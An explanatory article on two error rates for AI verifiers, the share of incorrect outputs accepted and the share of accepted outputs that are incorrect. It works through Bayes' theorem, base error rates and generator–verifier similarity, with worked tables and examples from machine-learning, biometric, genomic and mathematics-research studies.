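# Two error rates for AI verifiers: how often wrong outputs are accepted, and how often accepted outputs are wrong

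## The four outcomes of a check and the rates computed from them

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects the outputs of an AI system, called the generator. Examples include unit tests for generated code, a proof checker, a language model instructed to grade another model's answers, and a person who reads a draft before it goes out. Verifiers sometimes accept incorrect outputs, and two rates measure how often this happens: the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, and the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect. Both divide the same count of mistakes by different totals, so the results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

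Counting a verifier's mistakes also requires a reference label for each output, which is a judgement from another source of whether the output was correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, benchmarked 37 language models on nine sets of problems and then had models judge one another's solutions. The verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The reference labels came from an answer key for questions with a single right answer and, for Sudoku, which can have several valid solutions, from a check against the rules of the puzzle.

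Reference labels can be wrong too. A verifier's error rate is always a rate of disagreement with some reference, so it is about as trustworthy as that reference. When Lu and colleagues compare a final answer with a key, a solution that reaches the right number through a broken argument counts as correct, and a verifier that rejects it for that reason is marked wrong. Inspectors of manufactured goods have long faced a similar limit. The inspection guide JCGM (2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, illustrates decisions to accept or reject an item with true values that "cannot be known", since the inspector has only measurements.

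### One table, several divisions

An output is correct or incorrect, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, so a check has four possible outcomes. JCGM names them valid acceptance, false acceptance, false rejection and valid rejection. Take a generator that produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them incorrect, and a verifier that accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the incorrect ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
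|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 (valid acceptance) | 80 (false rejection) | 800 |
| Incorrect | 20 (false acceptance) | 180 (valid rejection) | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepted 20 incorrect outputs. Those 20 are 10% of the 200 incorrect outputs (the false-accept rate), 2.7% of the 740 accepted outputs (the accepted-error rate), and 2% of all 1,000 outputs (the accepted-error share).

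Three more quantities come from the same table. The base error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are incorrect before any check, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The true-accept rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 720 in 800, or 90%. In *Odds Law*, a preprint on building reliable systems out of unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) writes β for the true-accept rate and α for the false-accept rate, and summarizes a verifier by the likelihood ratio β/α, which is 9 here. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an accepted output is correct are the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio. Here, correct outputs outnumber incorrect ones by 4 to 1 before the check and by 36 to 1 among the accepted outputs.

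### What each rate is good for

The false-accept rate measures how well a verifier stops errors. It is computed only from incorrect outputs, so a developer can use it to compare two verifiers on the same batch of wrong answers, or to find the kinds of mistakes a verifier misses. The true-accept rate is also needed, because a verifier that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero but is useless.

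Someone who holds a single output that has passed the check needs the accepted-error rate, because they know the output is among the 740 but not whether it is among the 200 or the 800. This rate has a long history in selective classification, where a classifier attaches a confidence score to each prediction and abstains when the score is too low. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, use its usual name, selective risk, and give the example of a doctor quoting it to a patient whose prediction the system has accepted. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) uses the same terms for AI work in safety-critical engineering, with "coverage" for the share of inputs on which the classifier predicts. Coverage in the worked example is 74%. For a verifier that rejects everything, the accepted-error rate is zero divided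 by zero, which is undefined. Aksu gives such a system a reliability of zero by convention, which prevents it from getting a perfect score.

The accepted-error share is the figure to use for planning. An operator who runs 10,000 outputs a day through this check should expect to release 200 errors a day, and can estimate their cost. This share can change even when the accepted-error rate does not. Suppose a second, much stricter verifier accepts 360 of the 800 correct outputs and 10 of the 200 incorrect ones. Its accepted-error rate is 10 in 370, the same 2.7% as before, so a recipient has no reason to prefer either verifier. But its accepted-error share is 1%, half that of the first verifier, and it also releases half as many correct outputs.

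The accepted-error share is a fraction of the outputs generated, not of those released. If an operator has promised customers 1,000 answers, it must generate about 1,350 outputs if it uses the first verifier and about 2,700 if it uses the stricter one. Either way, about 27 of the 1,000 released answers are wrong, so the stricter verifier's apparent advantage disappears.

The choice between the two denominators can change which method ranks best. Traub and colleagues call the accepted-error share generalized risk, and they argue that researchers who compare methods across many confidence thresholds should average it instead of selective risk. In their view, selective risk treats the selection as already made and ignores the rejected cases. They also argue that averaging selective risk over thresholds gives too much weight to the few failures with very high confidence, so a system can improve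 in one respect and still get a worse score. When they tested 13 confidence-scoring methods on six data sets, changing the metric substantially altered the rankings on five of them. They do not object to selective risk at a single fixed threshold, which is how most deployed verifiers operate.

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In the worked example it is 900 in 1,000, or 90%, but a verifier that accepted everything would still score 80%, because 80% of the outputs are correct. For this sort of reason, Lu and colleagues find accuracy alone an incomplete guide to a verifier's usefulness. They define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of all outputs that are correct. The verifier in the table has a gain of 17.3 percentage points (97.3% minus 80%), and the one that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

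Rejections also have an error rate. Of the 260 outputs that the verifier rejected, 80 (31%) were correct. A rejection from this verifier is therefore not proof of a mistake, even though it rejects only 10% of correct outputs.

### Why the usual names mislead

Most of the literature on AI verifiers borrows its terms from diagnostic testing, but the verdict that counts as "positive" varies. Lu and colleagues treat acceptance as positive, so a false positive is an incorrect output that the verifier accepts. In a detector of bad content, such as a spam filter or a monitor for dangerous requests, the flag is positive, so a false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags. The 20 false acceptances in the table are false positives under the first convention and false negatives under the second, and the 80 false rejections are the reverse. Traub and colleagues also study accepting and rejecting,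 but they code a failure as 1 and so follow the second convention.

The reversal is easy to miss in the worked example because the false positive rate happens to be 10% either way. It is 20 in 200 when acceptance counts as positive and 80 in 800 when flagging does. The reversal is visible in precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, which is 97% (720 in 740) when acceptance counts as positive and 69% (180 in 260) when flagging does.

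People who agree on what "positive" means can still confuse the two rates, because the rates have different denominators. Statisticians reserve "false positive rate" for the false-accept rate and call the accepted-error rate the false discovery rate. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, complain that the two are "often mistakenly equated". In a genome study, researchers test thousands of genes and call some of them significant. A gene with no real effect corresponds to an incorrect output, and calling a gene significant corresponds to accepting an output. One team they discuss tested 3,226 genes for a difference between two kinds of tumour, with a cutoff that lets through 0.1% of the genes that have no real difference. The team found 51 genes, of which about three, or roughly 6%, would be expected to be false positives. A reader who took the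 0.1% as the chance that a reported gene was spurious would have underestimated that chance by a factor of about 60.

Storey and Tibshirani also describe a yeast study that used the same 0.1% cutoff and estimated that about 6–10% of its 3,985 reported interactions were "false positives". The estimate isn't wrong, but a paper can use "false positive" for both numbers without stating what each is a percentage of.

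The standard names line up as follows, with acceptance as the positive verdict:

| Rate | Counts in the example | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate (α) | 20 of 200 incorrect | 10% | false positive rate; one minus specificity |
| True-accept rate (β) | 720 of 800 correct | 90% | true positive rate; sensitivity; recall; completeness (Aksu) |
| Accepted-error rate | 20 of 740 accepted | 2.7% | false discovery rate; one minus precision; selective risk |
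| Accepted-error share | 20 of 1,000 outputs | 2% | generalized risk (Traub and colleagues) |

Strictly, the false discovery rate is the accepted-error proportion averaged over repetitions of a study, but the difference hardly matters when the counts are large. Aksu uses α for the false-accept rate, whereas in one family of methods that *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reviews, α is a ceiling that the user sets on expected loss. JCGM's term "false acceptance" is clear about which mistake is meant, but it still needs a denominator to become a rate.

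### The same problem at the door

This problem arose in biometric access control well before it arose with language models. A fingerprint or face reader is a verifier that checks a person's claim to be an authorized user. An impostor's claim corresponds to an incorrect output. The false match rate is the probability that the reader accepts an impostor, and the false nonmatch rate is the probability that it rejects a legitimate user.

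Suppliers advertise the false match rate. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the probability that a random person could unlock someone else's phone is less than 1 in 1 million with Face ID and less than 1 in 50,000 with Touch ID, rising to as much as 1 in 10,000 if the owner enrols five fingerprints. Apple adds that a false Face ID match is more likely for twins, siblings who resemble the owner and children under 13. All of these figures apply only when the wrong person is holding the phone, so they don't measure what share of successful unlocks are by the wrong person.

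Esposito (2012) points out in *Debunking some myths about biometric authentication* that the buyer of an access system wants to know how likely it is that an admitted user is an impostor, but suppliers highlight the two match rates, neither of which is that probability. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) gives the example of a college dormitory whose reader has a false match rate and a false nonmatch rate of 0.1% each, where one attempt in every 1,000 comes from an impostor. In 1,000 attempts, the reader admits about 998 of the 999 residents, and it has a one in a thousand chance of admitting the impostor. The council therefore puts the correctness of a match at 99.9999%, which means that about one in a million of the people admitted is an impostor. This accepted-error rate is a thousand times lower than the advertised false match rate. The reader also refuses,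 on average, one resident for each impostor it refuses, so half of all refusals are mistakes.

The council's explanation also swaps the names of its two error rates, attributing the refused resident to the false match rate and the stopped impostor to the false nonmatch rate. Both rates are 0.1%, so the swap doesn't affect the arithmetic, just as reversing the meaning of "positive" doesn't change the figures for the 1,000 outputs above.

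A short brief of the same report, the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), warns that the two match rates often greatly overstate the confidence a system deserves. This is right for the brief's examples, which all concern refusals, but for admissions to the dormitory the match rates understate the confidence deserved. In the genome study, by contrast, the accepted-error rate was far above the false positive rate. So no rule of thumb is safe, including treating the advertised figure as a worst case.

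Suppliers quote the rate at which impostors are accepted partly because they can measure it in a laboratory. A phone manufacturer can try strangers' fingerprints against enrolled phones and count the matches. The National Research Council notes that no amount of laboratory testing can determine how many impostors a system will face, and that the number may change once impostors learn about the system. For a phone, the number of thieves who touch the sensor depends on where the owner leaves it.

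## How the base error rate links the two rates

The base error rate of an AI system's outputs corresponds to the share of attempts made by impostors. Anyone who knows the base error rate and the verifier's false-accept and true-accept rates can calculate the accepted-error rate exactly.

### The formula and its odds form

A share *e* of the generator's outputs is incorrect, and the verifier accepts a share α of those, so outputs that are both incorrect and accepted make up *e*α of the total. The correct outputs are the remaining 1 − *e*, and the verifier accepts a share β of them, which adds (1 − *e*)β. The sum of these two products is the acceptance rate, meaning the share of all outputs that pass. Dividing the incorrect part by the sum gives Bayes' theorem for this case:

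accepted-error rate = *e*α / (*e*α + (1 − *e*)β)

In the worked example, *e* is 0.2, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. The formula gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, which matches the count of 20 errors among 740 accepted outputs.

The same relation has a form that is easier to remember. Multiplying the base error rate by the false-accept rate gives the accepted-error share, and so does multiplying the acceptance rate by the accepted-error rate. Therefore:

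acceptance rate × accepted-error rate = *e* × α

In the example, 74% of 2.7% and 20% of 10% are both 2%. The accepted-error rate is therefore higher than the false-accept rate when the share of outputs that are wrong is larger than the share the verifier accepts, and lower when it is smaller.

The odds form comes from dividing the correct accepted outputs by the incorrect ones. The acceptance rate cancels, which leaves:

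odds of correctness after acceptance = ((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (β / α)

Aksu calls this the "verification odds law" for AI pipelines. In Aksu's example, the generator is right 55% of the time and the verifier has a β of 0.8 and an α of 0.2. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4, from 1.22 to 4.89, so 83% of accepted answers are correct. The mathematics is not new, because Aksu's short proof applies Bayes' rule to the event that the verifier accepts.

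Only the ratio of β to α appears in the odds form. The stricter verifier in the earlier comparison halved both β and α, so its likelihood ratio was still 9 and the accepted-error rate did not improve.

The formula is exact when *e*, α and β all describe the same batch of outputs. If a developer takes α and β from a benchmark and *e* from somewhere else, the result is a prediction, and it will be wrong if the new outputs contain mistakes that are harder or easier to catch than those in the benchmark. Aksu's lemma rules out this problem by assuming that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's, given whether the answer is correct. Real false-accept rates change with the generator, but the rest of this section holds α fixed unless noted, to isolate the effect of the base error rate.

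### One verifier at six base error rates

The table applies the verifier from the worked example (α of 10%, β of 90%) to 1,000 outputs from six generators of very different quality.

| Base error rate | Outputs accepted | Incorrect among them | Accepted-error rate | Reduction in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 892 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 820 | 10 | 1.2% | 8.8 |
| 20% | 740 | 20 | 2.7% | 17.3 |
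| 50% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 40 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 50% | 40 |
| 99% | 108 | 99 | 92% | 7.3 |

The false-accept rate is 10% in every row, but the accepted-error rate varies by a factor of about 800. It is roughly 1/90 of the false-accept rate in the top row and nine times the false-accept rate in the bottom row.

When errors are rare, the verifier divides the error rate by about nine, its likelihood ratio. When nearly everything is wrong, the same ratio lowers the error rate much less. A ninefold increase in the odds of correctness, from 1:99 to 9:99, still leaves 11 of every 12 accepted outputs wrong.

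The last column shows what Lu and colleagues call verifier gain. The gain is small when the base error rate is very low, because there are few wrong outputs to reject, and when it is very high, because most accepted outputs are still wrong. For a likelihood ratio of 9, the gain peaks at a base error rate of 75%, which falls to 25% among accepted outputs. A task's base error rate can therefore make the gain low even if the verifier discriminates well on that task.

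*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise in the training of language models, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Their likelihood ratios are about 2.5 and 30. At a base error rate of 10%, the formula gives accepted-error rates of 4.3% for the language-model verifier and 0.4% for AceMath-7B-RM. At a base error rate of 90%, the rates are 78% and 23%, respectively.

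These results show that nearly a quarter of accepted answers can be wrong even when the false-accept rate is 2%. They can't be used to rank the verifiers, though, because the incorrect answers given to AceMath-7B-RM were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a generator's own mistakes.

### Why a balanced test set hides the mistake

Setting the accepted-error rate equal to α and simplifying gives the condition under which the two rates coincide:

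*e* / (1 − *e*) = β / (1 − α)

For the verifier in the table, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so the two rates are equal when half the outputs are incorrect. On a test set of 1,000 such outputs, the verifier accepts 50 of the 500 incorrect ones and 450 of the 500 correct ones. Because there are 500 incorrect outputs and 500 accepted outputs, dividing 50 by either total gives 10%, so using the wrong total doesn't change the result.

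A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs is a natural choice, because it provides plenty of examples of each and because a verifier that accepts everything scores only 50%. A developer who tests on such a set and reports that "10% of what passes is wrong" is correct about the test set, and the results would not show whether the developer had confused the two rates. The mistake appears only when the base error rate changes. If the same verifier checks a generator that is wrong 90% of the time, half of what passes is wrong.

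The match at 50% is exact only if the verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects at the same rate. If half the outputs were wrong, the MATH-500 verifier would have a false-accept rate of 33.6% and an accepted-error rate of 28.6%, while AceMath-7B-RM would have rates of 2.0% and 3.2%. The two rates cross at a base error rate of 56% for the MATH-500 verifier and 38% for AceMath-7B-RM. The dormitory reader operates far below its crossing point and the genome study was above its own, so the two examples erred in opposite directions.

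By the same arithmetic, a rejection multiplies the odds that an output is incorrect by (1 − α) / (1 − β). In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested automatic checkers that look for invented or inaccurate references in scientific papers. Their benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries, and about 54% of the entries in the split used for their main comparison are faulty. On that split, one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 47.6% of the faulty entries and 5.0% of the valid ones, so about 92% of its flags were correct.

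A conference that screens submissions will see a much smaller share of faulty references. Suppose it is 2%, or 200 in 10,000. At the same rates, the checker flags about 95 faulty references and 490 valid ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. It also passes about 105 faulty references, more than half of them, and yet only 1.1% of the references it passes are faulty. That sounds like a good result until one recalls that the figure would have been 2% with no checker at all. (These counts leave out the 3% of entries on which the model gave no definite verdict.)

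Kim and colleagues compare checkers by the share of faulty references caught and the share of valid references wrongly flagged, since neither depends on how many faulty references the test set contains. They conclude that the rate of wrong flags limits deployment, because a person has to review every flag. This conclusion depends on faulty references being rare. If most references were faulty, missed ones would be the bigger problem.

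### When the verifier gets worse and the results get better

An operator who audits only released outputs can watch the accepted-error rate fall while the verifier deteriorates. Suppose that a new generator lowers the base error rate from 50% to 10%, and that over the same period the verifier's false-accept rate rises from 10% to 30%, with β still at 90%. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Before | After |
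|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outputs | 500 | 100 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 50 | 30 |
| All outputs accepted | 500 | 840 |
| False-accept rate | 10% | 30% |
| Accepted-error rate | 10% | 3.6% |

Users now receive fewer errors because the generator has improved, even though the verifier has become worse. The verifier used to stop nine in ten incorrect outputs and now stops seven in ten, and its likelihood ratio has fallen from 9 to 3. With the old verifier, the new generator's accepted-error rate would have been 1.2%, about a third of the current rate.

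The loss becomes visible if harder work returns the base error rate to 50%. Then 25% of accepted outputs will be wrong, compared with 10% before any of these changes. An operator who took the earlier fall in this share as evidence of a stronger check might have given the system harder tasks because of it.

The operator can separate the two effects with one more measurement. Rearranging the identity from the start of this section gives:

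α = acceptance rate × accepted-error rate / *e*

In the later period this is 84% × 3.6% / 10%, or 30%. The acceptance rate comes from the system's logs, and the accepted-error rate comes from an audit of released outputs. To estimate the base error rate, someone must also label outputs that the verifier rejected, or a sample of outputs drawn before the verifier checks them. Without those labels, the audit gives only the product *e* × α, not the separate values of *e* and α.

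### How low the false-accept rate has to be

Developers often start from the other end, with a limit on the share of released outputs that may be wrong. Writing *t* for this target and solving the formula for α gives the highest false-accept rate that meets it:

α = β × (*t* / (1 − *t*)) × ((1 − *e*) / *e*)

With β at 90%, the limits are:

| Base error rate | Highest α for a 5% target | Highest α for a 1% target |
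|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 19% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 0.91% |
| 90% | 0.53% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.048% | 0.009% |

If the base error rate is at or below the target, the outputs meet the target without a check. As the base error rate rises above the target, the limit on α tightens quickly. The verifier with an α of 10% can meet a 1% target only while the base error rate is below about 8.3%. To meet the same target, the verifier can accept at most one in 1,000 incorrect outputs from a generator that is wrong 90% of the time, and about one in 11,000 from a generator that is wrong 99% of the time.

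Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, solves the same equation for the likelihood ratio to study the tools that American courts use to label defendants "high risk" before trial. The "high risk" label corresponds to acceptance, and a later arrest for a violent offence corresponds to a correct output. If 3% of defendants are later arrested for a violent offence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 for its label to be right even half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6.

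The paper describes the relationship as standard in epidemiology, and its figures apply to any verifier. If only 1% of a generator's outputs are correct, the verifier needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of the accepted outputs to be correct, and a ratio of 891 for nine in ten to be correct.

Some verifiers produce a score, and the operator accepts every output above a cutoff. Pollanen proves that recalibrating the scores doesn't reduce the share of accepted outputs that are wrong if the cutoff moves with the scale. Recalibration changes the scale so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right, but it keeps the outputs in the same order, so the same outputs pass and α and β are unchanged. A verifier that misses the target needs a different cutoff or better information about which outputs are wrong. Raising the cutoff usually lowers both α and β, so it helps only if α falls by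 a larger proportion. The other option is a better generator. Lowering the base error rate from 90% to 50% allows α to be nine times as high for the same target and β.

### A high base error rate in practice

We should expect most attempts at unsolved mathematics problems to fail. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led from Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and includes a verifier, also a language model, that judges them. The team relied on this verifier because team members couldn't have checked answers to all 700 problems themselves.

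Aletheia returned answers to 212 problems as potentially correct, and mathematicians graded those. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, which often made it trivial, so only 13 were what the paper calls "meaningfully correct". The counts support several percentages, with different denominators:

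| Quantity | Counts | Value | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with an accepted answer | 212 of 700 | 30% | problems attempted |
| Accepted answers that are flawed | 137 of 200 | 68.5% | accepted answers with a definite grade |
| Accepted answers that are flawed or miss the intended problem | 187 of 200 | 93.5% | accepted answers with a definite grade |
| Problems with a meaningfully correct answer | 13 of 700 | 1.9% | problems attempted |

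The second and third rows are accepted-error rates under two definitions of an error. If the 12 ambiguous answers were all counted as right, the first rate would be 65% and the second 88%; if they were all counted as wrong, the rates would be 70% and 94%. The 1.9% in the last row overstates how often the agent proves open conjectures, because only four of the 13 answers appear to be new, and two of those are partial. For four of the other nine, the team later found an independent solution in the literature, and for the remaining five, Aletheia itself had identified a published one.

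The verifier's false-accept rate is not among these percentages and can't be calculated from the published counts. The paper gives no grades for the 488 problems without an accepted answer, so we don't know how many incorrect answers the verifier rejected. We can still estimate a range if we count one outcome per problem, leave out the ambiguous cases and use the "technically correct" standard. If Aletheia had the wrong answer to all 488, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 incorrect answers, or 22%. The rate was higher if some of the 488 were right, and 100% if all of them were.

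The 22% figure assumes that the verifier passed every right answer, which is the most favourable assumption the counts allow. On that assumption, the verifier would have stopped nearly four in five wrong answers, but 68.5% of the answers it passed were still flawed because the base error rate was 91%. That accepted-error rate is not evidence that the verifier was useless, since it reduced what people had to read from 700 problems to 212 answers.

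Even the lower limit of 22% doesn't apply to the verifier's individual decisions. According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), Aletheia writes a draft, has the verifier judge it, and revises it until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. A problem may therefore involve many rejected drafts, and the counts include none of them. If most drafts were wrong and the verifier rejected most of them, its false-accept rate per draft could be well below 22%.

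The reference labels are uncertain too. Most of the mathematicians who graded in the first round weren't specialists in the relevant areas, and the team accepted noisier judgements in exchange for speed. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the original answer to problem 1051 considered it correct, but the fifth objected that an important step was described as "standard" but not proved. They still disagreed after discussing it, and Feng and colleagues used the answer from a later run instead.

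The accepted-error rate was much lower when Aletheia worked on easier material. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level math problems with an accuracy of 96%. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with an accuracy above 82% on those it answered. This is the direction the formula predicts, since harder problems have a higher base error rate. But Feng and colleagues caution that the Erdős run used a base model from November 2025 that was substantially weaker than the one behind these results. The verifier runs on the same base model as the generator, so its false-accept rate may have differed too.

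## Why the false-accept rate changes when the generator changes

The previous section held α fixed to isolate the effect of the base error rate. In practice, α often changes with the generator and can double without any change to the verifier.

### The rate is an average over kinds of error

Suppose wrong outputs come in several kinds. The verifier accepts a share α₁ of the first kind, α₂ of the second and so on, and the kinds make up shares w₁, w₂ and so on of all wrong outputs. Then:

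α = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …

The weights depend on the generator, so a new generator can change α even if the verifier accepts each kind of error as often as before.

Take the 200 incorrect outputs in the worked example. Suppose that 160 of them contain surface errors, such as two lines that contradict each other, and 40 contain coherent errors, where an early misstep leads to a tidy but wrong conclusion. The verifier accepts 5% of the surface errors and 30% of the coherent ones, which gives 8 + 12 = 20 false acceptances and the familiar 10%. A new version of the generator then makes a quarter as many surface errors and the same number of coherent ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

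| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Surface errors (accepted) | 160 (8) | 40 (2) |
| Coherent errors (accepted) | 40 (12) | 40 (12) |
| Base error rate | 20% | 8% |
| False-accept rate | 10% (20 of 200) | 17.5% (14 of 80) |
| Accepted-error rate | 2.7% (20 of 740) | 1.7% (14 of 842) |

α rises even though the new generator makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, because the errors that disappeared were mostly ones the verifier would have caught. A developer who kept using the old α would predict 8 accepted errors and an accepted-error rate of 1.0%, but the true rate is 1.7%.

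Whatever the mix of errors, the false-accept rate α stays between the lowest and highest rates for the individual kinds of error, here 5% and 30%. A developer who knows those rates but not how often the new generator makes each kind of error can use 30% as the worst case, provided that the new generator makes no new kinds of error.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each generator answered each problem 64 times, and each verifier judged eight of those answers, four right and four wrong where possible. To compare generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

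The verifier Qwen2.5-72B had a false-accept rate α of 32% on mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 83% on those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, so acceptance would give almost no information about whether an answer was correct. Some of the rise in α may come from similarities between the verifier and Qwen3-32B, since both are Qwen models. But α rose with generator strength for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas.

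Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to the kind of mistake stronger generators make. In their case studies, strong generators made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it to the end, while weak ones contradicted themselves. A separate language model searched the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from more capable generators. The table above shows the same change in the mix of mistakes.

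On harder problems, meaning those the 15 models solved less often, the verifiers accepted fewer correct answers, so β fell, but α showed no clear trend. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. In the "hard" group, 39.1% of the false rejections involved such a mistake. Harder problems therefore raise the accepted-error rate by raising *e* and lowering β, whereas a stronger generator lowers *e* but raises α.

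Using a larger verifier did not solve the problem in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both caught fewer errors as the generators improved. The gap between the two verifiers also narrowed, and with strong generators, neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. Checking helped weaker generators a lot. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

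### Splitting a change into two parts

When an operator replaces one generator with another, the accepted-error rate changes partly because *e* has changed and partly because α has. The two false-accept rates for Qwen2.5-72B make a useful example. Suppose, for illustration, that Llama-3.1-8B gets half of a workload wrong, that Qwen3-32B gets a fifth wrong, and that β is 90% for both. Out of 1,000 outputs from each:

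| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outputs | 500 | 200 |
| False-accept rate | 32% | 83% |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 160 | 166 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 450 | 720 |
| Accepted-error rate | 26.2% | 18.7% |

The better generator makes 300 fewer mistakes, but the verifier accepts six more mistakes than before. The accepted-error rate still falls by 7.5 percentage points because many more correct outputs pass.

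The 7.5-point fall in the accepted-error rate can be split between the base error rate *e* and α by changing one at a time. If *e* fell to 20% and α stayed at 32%, the accepted-error rate would fall 18 points to 8.2%. Raising α to 83% would then add 10.5 points. But the split depends on which changes first. If α rises first, it adds almost 22 points, and the fall in *e* then removes a little over 29. Averaging the two orders gives about −23.7 points for *e* and +16.2 for α.

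The odds form avoids this ambiguity, because its parts multiply:

odds that an accepted output is wrong = (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (α / β)

Moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B multiplies the first factor by 0.25 and the second by 2.6, so the odds are multiplied by 0.65. If β also changes, the odds are multiplied again by the old β divided by the new β.

An operator who assumed that α would carry over would have expected the odds to fall by 75%, and they fell by 35%.

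### When a model checks its own mistakes

A generator's errors are also harder to catch if the verifier tends to make the same ones. Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families. They treated base models and post-trained models (those trained further to follow instructions or reason) as separate families.

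Among the 21 post-trained models, α rose with the verifier's accuracy at solving the problems itself in the first two pairings, but fell slightly across families. These trends come from a plot, so their directions are clearer than their sizes.

The false-accept rate could rise in self-verification because of either the verifier or the generator, since a more accurate model changes both. Its remaining errors may be harder for any verifier to catch. The same-family result is ambiguous too, because strong models tend to belong to families with other strong models. The verifiers judge roughly the same generators only in the cross-family pairing, where the better solvers were slightly better at rejecting errors.

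Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were, using 132 pairings of 12 models. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the generator's. The trend was in the same direction for a second measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigns to the generator's text.

Reasoning training made self-verification less useful. In two Qwen families, the trained models solved more problems and rejected fewer correct answers than the base models, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving. A keyword search found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognize, most of the remaining errors are ones it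 will miss again.

Separating the effect of resemblance from that of strength requires every verifier to judge every generator's errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged the same 20,394 wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how often each verifier accepts errors overall and how often each generator's errors are accepted overall. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were then between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it itself. At those two ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% or 93% of its own.

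A model with a general preference for its own output would also accept more of its right answers. Jin and colleagues tested for this on a smaller set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Models favoured their own answers in both groups, but the preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong answers. This difference ranged from −7 points for one model to +26 for another.

Models seem to accept their own wrong answers in large part because they repeat the original mistake. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 76% of 1,503 cases and the right one in only 8%. Hiding the first answer from the verifier therefore does little to make its judgement independent.

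The place where an error appears can matter as well. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop between the two:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own response / success rate with the error in the user's message)

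The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. This is the relative drop in success when the error is in the model's own response instead of the user's message, not the share of its own errors that a model misses. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that Tsui tested separately, succeeded on 91% of a set of trivial tasks when the error was in the user's message and on 46% when it was in its own response, a relative drop of 49%.

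The errors are identical, so the mix of errors can't explain this gap. Tsui traces it to training data, since most non-reasoning data sets contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap, and reasoning models generally showed little or no gap.

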